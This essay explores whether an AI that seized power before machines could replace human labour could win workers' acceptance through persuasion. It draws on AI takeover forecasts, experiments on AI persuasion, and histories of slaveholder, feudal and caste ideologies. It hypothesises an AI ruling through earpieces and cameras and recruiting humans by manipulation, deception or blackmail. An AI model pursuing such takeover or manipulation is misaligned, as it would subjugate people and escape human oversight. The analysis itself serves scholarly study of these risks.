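# Legitimating ideologies of ruling classes and the persuasive power of AI

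## Why rulers who depend on workers want to be believed

A legitimating ideology is a set of beliefs that rulers spread to present their rule as right, natural or good for the people under it. Slaveholders, feudal lords and high castes based theirs on religion, racial doctrine and paternalism, the doctrine that a master owes his subordinates care and they owe him obedience, as with a parent and child. These rulers had a practical reason to spread such beliefs, because they lived off the labor of the people they ruled. An AI that took power before machines could replace human labor would be in much the same position, because it would need miners, electricians and truck drivers to keep working. Could it persuade them to accept its rule, and could it do so better than earlier rulers could?

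The question applies to AI rulers only while they depend on human workers. That dependence would end with what Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, calls a self-sufficient AI population in a January 2026 post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She means AI systems, together with the robots, mines, power plants and chip factories that sustain them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Before that point, an AI that killed everyone would also be killing itself, but Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while they still depended on people for key physical tasks.

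Nobody knows how long AI would still need human workers. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree by decades in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Cotra thinks AI self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty. He grants that a decade or more before robots match human workers, an AI could make all the high-level decisions for a society, while people wearing cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. But he doesn't think people would put up with it.

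He may be right, depending partly on how many people the AI would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems rest on the work of tens of millions. Lee arrives at a similar figure for his society of earpieces, because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies some essential metal, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. An AI that needed tens of millions could hardly rely on a few bribes and threats, and would have to govern a workforce.

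### Force, reward and belief

*Work Incentives in Historical Perspective*, by Van der Linden and Lucassen, takes from the social scientists Chris and Charles Tilly three ways to get work out of people who would rather be doing something else. These are coercion, which consists of threats to inflict harm; compensation, "the offer of contingent rewards"; and commitment, "the invocation of solidarity". In plainer words, they are force, reward and belief.

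Commitment in the Tillys' sense includes pride in one's craft and loyalty to one's family. The part that matters to rulers is the belief that they have a right to govern, which a legitimating ideology is meant to create. OpenStax's *Power in Interpersonal Relations* summarizes the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's division of power into coercive, utilitarian and normative kinds, in which normative power rests on members' belief that the organization has a right to govern their behavior.

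The three means overlap in practice. The Tillys give the example of promising a fair day's pay for a fair day's work, which carries an unspoken threat of dismissal. An appeal to family honor likewise implies that the worker's parents will hear about poor work.

Marcel van der Linden argues in *Work Incentives and Forms of Supervision* that threats may get people to work hard, but not to work well. Threats also invite resistance and sabotage, and sabotage does more damage the more skilled and complicated the work is. Force therefore suits simple jobs that an overseer can easily watch.

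Even then, somebody has to watch the workers. An overseer can check results, such as whether a worker has hoed a quarter of an acre by evening, or effort, such as whether the worker is hoeing now. Results are difficult to check when tasks depend on one another, because nobody can tell whose work went wrong, and effort is difficult to check when the job takes skill. Some workers are nearly impossible to watch. Van der Linden gives the example of the herdsman, who wanders far off with the master's animals and whose good will the master has to win, often by making him a sort of junior partner. Orders are also never complete, so work breaks down when employees follow their instructions to the letter and do nothing else. This is why "working to rule" is an effective form of protest.

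In *Ideology and Political/Economic Institutions*, the economist Douglass North (1988) argues that people's sense of whether the rules are fair affects whether they shirk, steal and sabotage or work hard and keep to the spirit of an agreement. This matters to employers and governments because measuring what people do and enforcing the rules is expensive. A worker who believes in the arrangement partly supervises herself, so the ruler spends less on guards and inspectors and loses less to breakage and theft. North thinks it would be hard to explain why politicians and employers spend so much trying to convince people that an arrangement is fair if beliefs about fairness had no such effect.

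North also draws the converse, that if measurement and enforcement cost very little, what people believe makes very little difference. This complicates applying the argument to AI. In Lee's earpiece society, an AI watches every worker through a camera, so the ruler might have less use for an ideology than a slaveholder with two overseers and a thousand acres.

An AI that could watch its workers would have less need to be believed, but probably still some, because seeing a worker loosen a bolt does not stop him. An AI that lacked robots good enough to repair a power line might also lack robots good enough to police a city, though armed drones may well be easier to build than a robot electrician. If it relied on human guards, it would have to pay, frighten or convince them. Workers could also withhold their skill. Lee observes that much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running is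 tacit. Thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs, and the textbooks don't cover it. A camera can show a technician standing at the machine, but it can't easily show that she knows what is wrong with it and has decided to keep quiet.

An AI could simply pay people to work for it, which is the most obvious reason to doubt that everything would depend on persuasion. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, lists ways that AIs hostile to humanity might recruit human allies, including manipulation, deception, blackmail, and genuine promises of better treatment later. An AI that ran an economy well could offer good wages. Many people work for employers they have no strong feelings about, and many might work for an AI on the same terms.

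Wages have a weakness peculiar to this scenario, which is that good pay today doesn't assure workers of an income once the AI no longer needs them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that repeated trade between humans and an AI lasts only while further trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the deal, and that the gains from trading with humans fall to zero as the AI's dependence on them ends. A worker who followed that argument would see that each robot she builds for the AI brings closer the day when nobody has a reason to pay her. The AI would need her either to trust a promise about the future or not to think much about it, so even an AI that pays well would have to shape her beliefs.

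### Obeying and agreeing

Suppose two electricians keep the power on at a data center under an AI government. Ana thinks the AI governs better than any parliament did and has a right to her obedience. Ben thinks it is a usurper, and he comes to work because his family needs the rations. They arrive at the same hour and do the same repairs. When the cameras fail one night, Ana finishes the job, but Ben goes home early or does something worse, such as sabotaging the equipment.

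Ana and Ben both acquiesce, which means that they don't resist, whether from fear, a lack of alternatives or any other reason. Only Ana accepts the AI's rule, because acceptance means believing that the ruler's position is justified. The psychologists French and Raven distinguish between motives in a similar way. In the version in Andrews University's *French & Raven Power Taxonomy*, people may comply to get a reward or avoid a punishment, as Ben does, or because they believe that someone has the right to make a request and that they have an obligation to comply, as Ana does.

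The same classification lists expert power separately, where people comply because they believe someone knows the best way to do a thing. Expert power is easy to confuse with acceptance when the ruler is an AI. A third electrician might follow the AI's wiring instructions as readily as she would follow a doctor's advice, and have no opinion about whether the AI should run the country.

Much of the dispute about both history and AI depends on the difference between acquiescence and acceptance. A quiet workforce is evidence only of acquiescence. Evidence of acceptance has to come from what people do or say when they can safely disobey. North suggests a similar measure of an ideology's strength, which is how much people will give up to keep their side of a bargain when they could get away with cheating.

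### Persuasion and manipulation

A ruler might use honest or dishonest means to bring Ben round to Ana's view. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by AI, defines influence as any way of changing what someone believes or does. Persuasion is influence that works through the person's own thinking and that the person can, in principle, resist, so forcing someone at gunpoint doesn't count. The review divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion is open about what it is doing and appeals to reason, evidence and sound argument. Manipulation is covert and exploits weak points in how someone makes decisions. Deception is manipulation that works by planting false beliefs.

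Persuasion differs from manipulation in that people could see how it changed their minds and still endorse the result. People can retrace a good argument that convinced them, but feel "played" when they discover a manipulation. An AI could therefore win acceptance without manipulating anybody. If its rule really did leave people better off, it could truthfully tell them so and show them the figures.

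The line is unclear in just the cases a ruler would favor. If the AI tells Ben that power cuts have halved since it took over, which is true, but leaves out that rations have shrunk, every statement is accurate and the overall picture is false. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line. They use "persuasion" for both sorts, partly because people and AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion will probably use a mixture. An experiment that finds a shift in opinion therefore does not by itself show which sort produced it.

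### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of these experiments use conversational AI, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that exchanges messages with a person in ordinary language. The program runs on a large language model. Developers train the model on hundreds of billions of words or more to predict how people use language, then train it further on people's reactions to its answers. Because the program composes each reply on the spot, it can respond to the specific objection a person has just typed.

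In a typical experiment, which Jack Clark describes in the newsletter *Import AI 462*, researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions asked participants to rate their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader.

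Random assignment lets researchers attribute a later difference between the groups to the conversation with the AI. With a large enough sample, chance makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else. If people chose for themselves whether to talk to the AI, those who chose it might already have been more open to its case, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the conversation from existing differences between the groups.

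In an invented example, 2,000 volunteers rate the statement "An AI should have the final say over how a city shares out its electricity." Half then talk to an AI that argues for the statement, while the comparison group talks to the same AI about gardening. Both groups start with an average rating of 38. Afterward, the first group averages 46 and the comparison group averages 40.

It is tempting to say that the AI moved people by 8 points. But the gardeners rose by 2 points without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering the same question twice had set them thinking. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups after the conversation:

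46 − 40 = 6 points.

Researchers often restate such a result in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 24 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 standard deviations. Researchers can then compare the result with those of studies that used other scales, such as 1 to 7, on which "6 points" would mean something different.

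The size of the groups also matters. With 1,000 people in each, the usual margin of error on the difference is about 2 points either way, so a 6-point effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 in each, the margin would be nearly 7 points, and the same effect could easily be due to chance.

An effect of 6 points is an average. It could come from nearly everyone shifting slightly or from one person in ten shifting by 60 points, so it does not mean that the AI converted 6% of its audience. If the answers follow a rough bell curve, the share of people above the midpoint of 50 would rise from about 34% to about 43%. That increase would be large in a close referendum, but it would still leave most of the population unconvinced.

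What the result shows also depends on what the comparison group did. If that group had a chat about gardening, the result shows how much the AI's arguments moved people. If it talked with a human persuader, as in the experiment Clark describes, the result shows only how much better or worse the AI did than the human. A difference of zero could mean that both were very effective or that both were useless.

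Ratings are also self-reported. Volunteers in an anonymous experiment have little to lose by giving their real opinion, but if Ben were filling in the same form for the AI that issues his rations, he would be wise to put down 95 whatever he believed.

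## The case that ruling ideas kept the ruled obedient

No surveys record what medieval serfs believed, so the case that they and people like them accepted their place rests mainly on what their rulers taught them and how seldom they rebelled. Marxists built most of this case, since they had to explain why the revolutions they expected so often failed to happen. Its boldest version is the dominant ideology thesis, the claim that subordinate classes adopt the beliefs of the ruling class and that these beliefs keep them obedient.

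### Who produces the ideas

Marx wrote in *The German Ideology*, a manuscript he produced with Friedrich Engels in 1845–46, that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas." They argued that a class that owns the land and the workshops also controls the "means of mental production", which in their day would have included printing presses, pulpits and universities. People who own none of these mostly have to rely on ideas that others supply. Within the ruling class, a few specialists earn their living by perfecting the class's illusions about itself, while the other members are too busy running things to develop them.

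Marx and Engels add that any class that takes power has to present its own interest as everybody's. A rising class often removes burdens from other people as well as from itself, and Marx noted in the margin that the illusion of common interests is true at first. Rulers can therefore start with an honest case and keep repeating it after the facts have changed. An AI that came to power by ending blackouts would have the same advantage.

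Marx and Engels qualified their claim with "generally speaking", though readers often take the passage to mean that workers simply believe what their masters believe. Elsewhere in the same manuscript they wrote that for the mass of workers the philosophers' notions "do not exist", and that circumstances had long since dissolved whatever religion the workers once had. That would leave the ruling ideas with little influence over the people they were supposed to pacify.

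Antonio Gramsci had more reason to worry about consent. He had watched the factory occupations in Turin end in defeat in 1920, and he was leading Italy's Communist Party when the Fascist government jailed him in 1926. In *The Intellectuals*, a prison writing published after his death, Gramsci (1949) distinguishes the "spontaneous" consent that most people give to the ruling group from the state's power to coerce those who withhold it. Hegemony is his term for rule that rests on consent as well as force. *Antonio Gramsci*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the formula "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion". The rulers' use of police is therefore consistent with his theory, since he expected them to need police for the minority who refused consent and for crises in which consent failed.

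Gramsci thought consent came from the prestige a ruling group gains through its position in production, because people come to trust whoever seems to make the economy work. Rulers also give up some of their immediate interests to keep wider support, and they need people to explain the social order. In feudal Europe these were the clergy, who shared in the feudal ownership of land and for a long time monopolized schooling, morality, justice and charity. Many priests came from peasant families, but the peasantry had no thinkers who spoke for it as a class, and a peasant who got an education would probably end up explaining the world in ways that served landlords.

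Ordinary people end up with what Gramsci called common sense, a jumble of religion, folklore and practical wisdom. He thought it encouraged resignation, but also that people hold beliefs their own conduct contradicts. Hegemony of this sort doesn't require devotion, since a peasant could curse the lord and cheat on his dues but still be unable to imagine a village without a lord.

The French philosopher Louis Althusser asked how each new generation acquires such beliefs. Just as a mill owner has to replace worn-out machines, somebody has to replace worn-out workers with people who have the right skills and will submit to the rules. *Ideology and Ideological State Apparatuses* (Althusser, 1970) divides the institutions that secure this submission into two groups. The army, police, courts and prisons work mainly by force, while churches, schools, families and newspapers work mainly by ideology,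 although schools and churches also punish and expel. In the Middle Ages the Church dominated the second group because it handled education and much of communication as well as worship. Under capitalism the school has taken the Church's place. Children learn to read and add there, along with the manners that suit the jobs awaiting them, including, for future managers, how to give orders. Althusser points out that no other institution has every child as a compulsory audience for eight hours a day, five or six days a week.

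He wanted to explain why workers do their jobs "conscientiously", which reduces the need for overseers, as North described. But he called his claim about schools "precarious" and offered little evidence that pupils believe what they hear. He also conceded that the exploited find ways to fight back in schools and churches, so a ruling class can't lay down the law there as easily as it can through the police.

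### Genovese and the bargain on the plantation

The American historian Eugene Genovese applied Gramsci's theory to particular farms and families. His *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), a study of slavery in the American South, centers on paternalism.

Genovese sees a contradiction in the masters' position. The law treated a slave as an extension of the master's will, but the master depended on people who had wills of their own and could work well or badly. Paternalism was a way of living with this contradiction, in which masters claimed to have duties to their slaves. In a passage reprinted in *Genovese In The Classroom* (2006), a history teacher's blog post, Genovese writes that paternalism defined the slaves' forced labor as "a legitimate return to their masters for protection and direction".

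If slaves owed labor in return for protection, they had a claim to that protection, and a master who failed to provide it was in default. Because only a human being can be owed something, the doctrine also implied that slaves were human, which the law of property denied. Genovese counts this as a moral victory for the slaves.

The slaves made practical use of it by turning favors into rights. Genovese's 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books gives the examples of free Sundays and a long Christmas holiday. A planter who cancelled them could expect his slaves to retaliate with some form of destruction, which taught him what he couldn't do "if he wanted a crop". The slaves also had economic leverage, because planters needed them healthy and raising children. The United States had closed its Atlantic slave trade by 1808, and slaves were too expensive to work to death and replace. Masters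 encouraged slaves to live in families partly because a man with a wife and children was easier to control, and the slaves used this interest in family life to protect their own homes as best they could.

These gains had drawbacks. Suppose a planter lets each family keep a garden. Ten years later the families regard the gardens as theirs, and when a new overseer plows one up, they work slowly and break their hoes until he backs down. They have won by insisting that a proper master leaves gardens alone, which takes for granted that there will be a master. The families on the next plantation, whose owner never allowed gardens, have no part in the dispute. Genovese argued that paternalism undermines solidarity among the oppressed by "linking them as individuals to their oppressors". He interpreted even some killings this way. According to Wells's summary of the book, Genovese generally saw a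 slave's attack on a master as revenge for a broken bargain rather than rebellion against slavery.

Genovese did not think the slaves were content. He wrote that both sides accepted paternalism "but with radically different interpretations", and he treated the slaves' version as a weapon of resistance. They also built a religious and family life that their masters didn't control, and he credits them with laying "the foundations for a separate black national culture" (quoted in *Eugene Genovese on Slavery*, 2006). His New York Review of Books essay also includes a warning for any ruler who relies on loyalty. The slave who trusted his master and was betrayed could become the most dangerous rebel, because he had learned skill and self-control as a model servant. During the Civil War, house slaves whose owners thought of them as family fled to the Union army alongside the field hands, and the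 owners' letters are full of shock.

So Genovese places the slaves' attitude somewhere between acquiescence and acceptance. They could believe that masters had obligations, and that a particular master met them, without believing that anybody had a right to own them. According to a later essay in The New York Review of Books, the historians John Blassingame and Herbert Gutman refused to concede even the "cultural hegemony" that Genovese allowed the slaveholders.

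### Preaching obedience

Charles Colcock Jones, a Presbyterian minister and slaveholder in Liberty County, Georgia, wrote some of the best-known religious lessons for slaves. He designed part of *A Catechism of Scripture Doctrine and Practice for Families and Sabbath Schools* (1837) for "Oral Instruction of Colored Persons". The instruction had to be oral because teaching slaves to read was a crime in Georgia. The teacher asked questions and the class memorized the answers. According to the answers, servants were to obey their masters in all things and not be sullen or slow, answer back, or lie. If a master was hard to please and punished more than he should, the servant was still to do his best to please him. Servants who did their duty would have God's blessing as much as anyone else.

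One of the biblical verses Jones used tells servants to obey "not with eye-service", meaning not only while the master is looking. Rule by force has to guard against eye-service with constant supervision. A slave who believed the verse would work just as well after the overseer left, because he would think God was still watching.

In *The Religious Instruction of the Negroes. In the United States* (1842), a book for white ministers and slaveholders, Jones promised owners that religious instruction would bring greater subordination, less crime and a financial gain. He also reassured them with rules for missionaries, who were never to visit a plantation without permission, were to have nothing to do with the slaves' civil condition, and were to refuse to listen to tales about owners, drivers or work.

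Jones was probably sincere. Harriet Beecher Stowe, the abolitionist author of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, attacked this kind of teaching in *Is the System of Religion Which Is Taught the Slave the Gospel?*, but she credited his book with a spirit of "sincere and earnest benevolence". In 1847 Jones complained that slaveholders were "remiss in the discharge of their duties" to teach their slaves Christianity (quoted in Honeycutt 2023). If he was right, many slaves seldom heard the official lessons, whatever their effect on those who did.

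The full doctrine made demands on masters too. Alexander, in *The Religious Instruction of the Negroes*, recommends the advice of Richard Baxter, a seventeenth-century English minister, who told masters to begin by learning what limits God had put on their power over slaves. Slaves didn't always hear about these duties. The preface to *Scriptural Duties of Masters*, a collection by Meade, Young and colleagues, accuses the committee of a religious publishing society of printing instructions for slaves to obey the master "in all things" while suppressing whatever might teach the master his own duty.

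In 1807 a London press printed the so-called Slave Bible for missionaries to use in the British West Indies. It contains all or part of 232 of the 1,189 chapters in a standard Protestant Bible. Its editors kept the story of Joseph, who served faithfully in slavery and rose to govern Egypt, and Paul's instruction that servants obey their masters. They cut the Israelites' escape from Egypt and Paul's statement that in Christ "there is neither bond nor free". Every verse they printed was genuine, so they deceived by omission. Only a few copies survive, and nobody knows how many slaves ever heard one read.

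Medieval churchmen described serfdom as a fair exchange. In the 1020s Bishop Adalbero of Laon wrote that God's house has three orders, those who pray, those who fight and those who work, and that each depends on the other two. In this scheme the peasant feeds the knight and the priest, the knight protects the peasant, and the priest looks after the peasant's soul. Plantation paternalism described the same kind of bargain, but with an individual master instead of a whole class. Adalbero admitted that the serfs' tears and groans had no end. He was writing a Latin poem for the king of France, so serfs would have heard the idea, if at all, in a sermon.

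Hindu writers could justify caste by karma, the doctrine that what people do in one life determines how they are born into the next, without claiming that the high owed the low very much. According to the Chandogya Upanishad, an ancient Sanskrit scripture, those who behave well can expect to be reborn in a high caste, and those who behave badly as a dog, a pig or an outcaste. A low birth is therefore deserved. The Laws of Manu, a legal text about two thousand years old, gives the Shudras, the lowest of the four great classes, the single duty of serving the other three, and promises that a Shudra who serves humbly may be reborn higher. The sociologist Max Weber thought that revolution was inconceivable for anyone who firmly believed this, since the lowest castes had the most to gain by doing their duty.

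Karma has an advantage over paternalism as a tool of rule because the ruled cannot check whether its promises are kept. A Shudra had no way to find out whether his grandfather had been reborn as a Brahmin, whereas a slave could see whether the master had granted the Christmas holiday. It is less clear whether low castes learned the doctrine in this form, since the Laws of Manu was written for Brahmins and forbade them to explain the sacred law to a Shudra. Marx also mocked historians who thought the caste system had produced the division of labor in ancient India, because he believed the division of labor had produced the caste system. If he was right, karma might help explain why people put up with caste, but not why caste arose.

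### Racial doctrine and its audience

Slaveholders' racial doctrine presented subordination as natural. Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina gave a famous version of this doctrine in March 1858. He argued that every society needs a class to do its drudgery so that another class can provide progress and refinement. He called the lower class the "mud-sill", after the bottom timber of a house. He claimed that the South had been lucky to find a race strong and docile enough for the role, and too weak in intellect to cause trouble by aspiring to anything else.

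Hammond was addressing the United States Senate, and particularly Northerners. His speech was an appeal from one ruling class to another and was not meant to comfort slaves. He told the Northerners that their hired workers were slaves in all but name and were worse cared for than his own slaves. He also warned that these workers could vote, and that Northern property would be in danger if they ever realized how powerful the ballot box was.

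Samuel Cartwright, a physician in New Orleans, wrote for doctors and slaveholders. In an 1851 report to Louisiana's medical association, he described "drapetomania", a supposed mental disease that caused slaves to run away. He blamed masters who treated slaves as equals and masters who treated them cruelly. To prevent the disease, he advised masters to feed and house their slaves properly, keep them from wandering about at night, and treat them like children. If they still seemed sulky without cause, he recommended whipping. The advice is ordinary paternalism in medical language. When a man risks his life to escape his master, that is fairly good evidence that he doesn't accept his master's rule, but the diagnosis let owners treat the escape as a symptom of disease instead.

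Doctrines that never reached the slaves could still have helped keep them obedient. About three quarters of white families in the South owned no slaves, yet men from these families rode in the patrols that caught runaways. Racial doctrine gave these men a stake in the system by ranking even the poorest of them above every black person. A ruler may need to convince only his guards, not his workers, and the same would be true of an AI that relied on human police.

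### The rarity of revolt

The main argument for the power of ruling ideas is that the ruled far outnumbered their rulers but seldom threatened their rule. In 1860 the South had about four million slaves and fewer than 400,000 slaveholders. Nat Turner's rebellion in Virginia in 1831 killed about 55 whites, more than any other slave rebellion in the country's history, and militia put it down within days. Denmark Vesey's plot in Charleston in 1822 failed before it began, after slaves informed on it. In Russia, roughly 100,000 nobles owned more than twenty million serfs shortly before emancipation in 1861, and no rising had seriously threatened the nobles since Pugachev's rebellion in the 1770s.

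Rulers so heavily outnumbered could not have watched everyone. If all their subjects had been like Ben, the electrician who obeys only because he has to, they should have disobeyed far more often when no one was watching. Defenders of the argument conclude that something besides force kept people obedient, and belief is the obvious candidate. They can also point to the effort that went into the preaching, much as North pointed to the money employers spend on seeming fair.

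Comparing the South with Jamaica makes the argument somewhat stronger. Genovese thought paternalism flourished in the South because masters lived among their slaves. Many owners of Jamaican plantations lived in Britain and left hired managers in charge. Jamaica had much larger revolts, including one in 1831–32 that involved tens of thousands of slaves, as one would expect if paternalism kept slaves from rebelling. But about nine in ten people in Jamaica were slaves, whereas whites outnumbered slaves in the South by about two to one, so Jamaican rebels also had a better chance of winning.

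The argument from outcomes therefore assumes that the odds were good enough for people to rebel if they had wanted to. The slave states had about eight million white inhabitants, and most of them could be expected to side with the owners, so counting only slaveholders understates the size of the ruling group. The argument also treats open revolt as the measure of discontent, which leaves out the slow work, broken tools and escapes that Genovese counted as resistance. Finally, it assumes that the people the doctrines were supposed to subdue heard and believed them, although Hammond was addressing senators, Cartwright was addressing doctors and Adalbero was addressing a king.

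## The case that force and dependence did most of the work

Humbert of Romans, who led the Dominican order of preachers in the thirteenth century, complained that the poor seldom came to church or heard a sermon. If he was right, many serfs never heard a bishop's reasons for obeying their lord. The British sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner collected evidence of this kind in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980). They rejected the thesis and concluded that subordinate classes had mostly obeyed because they depended on their rulers for a living and had no realistic way out.

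### Who heard the message

*How to stay on top*, the journalist Ferdinand Mount's 1985 review of the book, repeats its findings on the Middle Ages. The poor did not take the sacraments regularly or know the basic message of Christianity. The preachers they did listen to kept condemning the selfishness of nobles and the gluttony of the clergy. The churches' reach was similarly limited in nineteenth-century Britain. *Ideology and Classes*, a summary of a 1978 paper by Abercrombie and Turner, quotes their doubt that churches could have drugged the masses with religion "when the working class was absent from the churches."

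The three sociologists thought the beliefs mattered mainly to the rulers. A feudal family kept its power by passing on its land undivided, so it had to know which children were legitimate, and younger sons had to accept inheriting little. Catholic teaching on marriage and chastity helped with both. Peasants with no estate to pass on had less use for these rules, and lords had less reason to care whether peasants believed in them.

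The sociologists explained the obedience of the poor with a phrase from Marx, the "dull compulsion of economic relations." A family that lives off a plot of the lord's land has to stay on good terms with him, and a factory worker has to turn up for work to pay the rent, whether or not they think the arrangement is fair.

The argument changes for the twentieth century. By then schools and mass media could reach nearly everyone, and *Late Capitalism*, the book's chapter on the period, grants that the transmission of ideology was "well developed and partly effective". But the ruling class no longer agreed on what to transmit. Workers had also won votes, unions and higher pay, which gave them ordinary reasons not to want a revolution. Some Marxists called this affluence a form of manipulation, but the sociologists replied that goods such as washing machines were simply useful.

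Mount agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence embarrassingly thin, and complained that one study of trade union leaders in Edinburgh might have to represent the whole working class. Hill, one of the three sociologists, later wrote that the first decade of Margaret Thatcher's government, with its open campaign to change what British people believed about markets and the state, seemed to challenge their conclusions about ideology.

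The book claims both that the poor rarely heard the rulers' doctrines and that they did not believe them when they did. If the doctrines failed mostly because the poor rarely heard them, a ruler with a better way of reaching people might succeed where the medieval Church failed. Only evidence about people who certainly heard the doctrines can settle whether they believed them.

### Therborn's reply

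In *The New Questions of Subjectivity*, the Swedish sociologist Göran Therborn, though a Marxist, agreed with the book that belief in the rulers' right to rule did little to keep the ruled in order. But he complained that the three sociologists had defined their target in three different ways, refuted only one of those versions, and never showed that Gramsci or Althusser held it.

His more important objection, in the section *Conceptions of Subjectivity*, is that they treated ideology only as beliefs about right and wrong. Therborn's own book, *The Ideology of Power and the Power of Ideology* (1980), adds beliefs about what exists and what is possible. A serf might think the lord a thief and still believe that there have always been lords, or that a revolt would end with his village burned. Either belief would keep him at work, and a ruler could encourage both. Therborn therefore counts fear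 and resignation as effects of ideology, whereas the three sociologists would have counted them as evidence that ideology was unnecessary.

This disagreement is partly about terminology. In this report's terms, Therborn describes ways to produce acquiescence without acceptance. But it is still unclear how much rulers gain by persuading people that resistance is hopeless. That may be easier than persuading them to accept the rulers, especially when resistance is in fact hopeless.

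### When the master leaves the room

James C. Scott, an American political scientist, thought historians had overestimated acceptance of ruling ideologies because they relied on what subordinates said in front of their superiors. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he contrasted this public performance with the hidden transcript, his term for what subordinates say about their rulers when the rulers cannot hear. One of his examples comes from the memoirs of Mary Livermore, a white governess from New England who worked on a Virginia plantation. Aggy, a slave cook, said nothing while the master beat her daughter over a supposed theft. After he left, she told Livermore she was waiting for a day of vengeance, with guns flashing and white people's blood running.

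Scott had found milder versions of the same thing in a Malaysian village of about seventy households, where he did fieldwork between 1978 and 1980. Combine harvesters had recently taken over work that poor families depended on. The poor stayed polite to the rich farmers who hired the machines, but called them misers behind their backs and stole their rice. Gangs of women who transplanted seedlings hinted that they might be too busy to plant for a farmer who had used a combine. Nobody rebelled, and someone visiting for a week would probably have thought the village was harmonious.

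Scott then separated two versions of the claim that ideology keeps people down. In the "thick" version, subordinates believe that the social order is just. In the "thin" version, they believe only that it is unavoidable and resign themselves to it. Many people who reject the thick version find the thin one obvious.

Scott rejected both versions. Against the thin version, he pointed out that people who had never seen a society without lords could still imagine one. European peasants told stories of lands without masters, and popular prints showed servants giving orders and horses riding their owners. Slaves and serfs also kept overestimating their chances and starting revolts that had almost no chance of success. If they had believed their condition was a law of nature, they would have underestimated their chances instead.

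He allowed two exceptions. People may accept a low position if they can expect to hold the high one later, as young men do in societies governed by elders. The doctrine of karma makes a similar promise, but the higher position comes in a later life. Rulers might also win real belief if they could isolate their subjects from one another and watch them constantly, as in some prison camps. Plantation owners never managed this, though an AI that spoke to every worker through an earpiece might come closer.

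Scott's theory is hard to disprove. A historian who applies it treats a slave's private curses against his master as sincere and any praise as pretense, so no source can count as evidence that a slave meant the praise.

The letters collected in Robert Starobin's *Privileged Bondsmen and the Process of Accommodation* (1971) show how hard it is to tell from letters alone whether slaves' professed loyalty was sincere. House servants of David Campbell, a governor of Virginia, expressed strong feelings for their own families and for their master and mistresses. They took pride in looking after his interests and showed little concern for the field hands. They may have meant all of it, but they apparently dictated the letters to a white scribe, and Starobin warns that slaves needed deception to survive.

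One test of the theory is whether people change their story for a different audience. In 1937 the Federal Writers' Project, a government program that recorded the memories of former slaves, sent two interviewers to an old woman in Charleston known as Susan Hamlin or Susan Hamilton. She told Jessie Butler, who was white and whom she may have taken for a welfare worker, about a kind master who seemed to have acquired slaves so that he could be good to them. She told Augustus Ladson, who was Black, about savage whippings and families broken up by sale. She may also have told Ladson what she thought he wanted to hear, and she was recalling events from more than seventy years before. Still, her praise depended on who was listening, which Scott would predict and which is hard to explain if slaves were contented.

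Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist who studies Egypt, made a different criticism of Scott in *Everyday Metaphors of Power* (1990). He argued that Scott treats power as either forcing the body or persuading the mind, so that anyone who remains unpersuaded counts as inwardly free. Mitchell thinks power also works through everyday arrangements, such as land titles, wage contracts and the layout of fields and villages, which come to seem fixed and independent of anyone's choices. A tenant can mock his landlord and still take the rent for granted.

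Mitchell is right that private mockery doesn't prove independence, but his objection does less damage to the claim that matters to a would-be persuader. If arrangements make tenants comply, then the landlord's speeches about their duties do not, and a ruler would do better to spend money on surveyors than on persuasion.

### The sermon on Onesimus

Charles Colcock Jones, the slaveholding minister from Georgia who wrote the catechism for slaves, provides evidence that the argument about empty churches lacks, because his audience certainly heard him.

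Jones preached to a gathering of slaves on Paul's letter to Philemon, a short New Testament book in which Paul sends Onesimus, traditionally thought to be a runaway slave, back to his master. Jones praised fidelity and obedience as Christian virtues and cited Paul's authority to condemn running away. By his own account, "one half of my audience deliberately rose up and walked off with themselves", and the rest did not look satisfied either. Afterward some swore that the Bible contained no such letter, and others told him they didn't care if they never heard him preach again. Slaves risked severe punishment just for questioning an owner.

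Angell (2016), in a Quaker sermon, attributes the story to Jones's diary and guesses at a date in the 1830s or 1840s. Historians usually trace it to the tenth annual report, printed in 1845, of the association of Georgia slaveholders that sponsored Jones. The event itself was earlier. Christian History Institute's *Oh, freedom*, by the historian Jay Case, places it three months into Jones's mission, which would be around March 1833.

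That November, Jones reported to his sponsors on his first year. His *Annual Report of the Missionary to the Negroes in Liberty County* omits the walkout. "I perceive no defect of interest in the congregations," he wrote, and added that success had equaled expectations. If the dates are right, Jones had watched half his listeners leave, yet he told the slaveholders paying for the mission that all was well and published his account of the walkout only about twelve years later. Historians who rely on what masters wrote about their slaves' contentment should worry about how many other walkouts nobody recorded.

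Case adds that Jones had preached against charms and sorcery that morning, and his listeners took it well. Much the same people heard him in the afternoon, so their objection can't have been simply that they distrusted a white slaveholder on every subject or disliked Christianity. They rejected the part that told them to stay enslaved. One of them told him the doctrine was "one-sided", and another that it was not the Gospel at all.

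The slaves also kept coming to church. By 1843 the county's Sunday schools had about six hundred pupils, according to the Association for the Religious Instruction of the Negroes' *Ninth Annual Report*. The report also includes a letter from someone elsewhere in the South who had met a minister convinced that preaching to slaves was useless. The minister told the letter writer that he had preached about "their duty to their masters." One of his listeners had fallen asleep and some had left.

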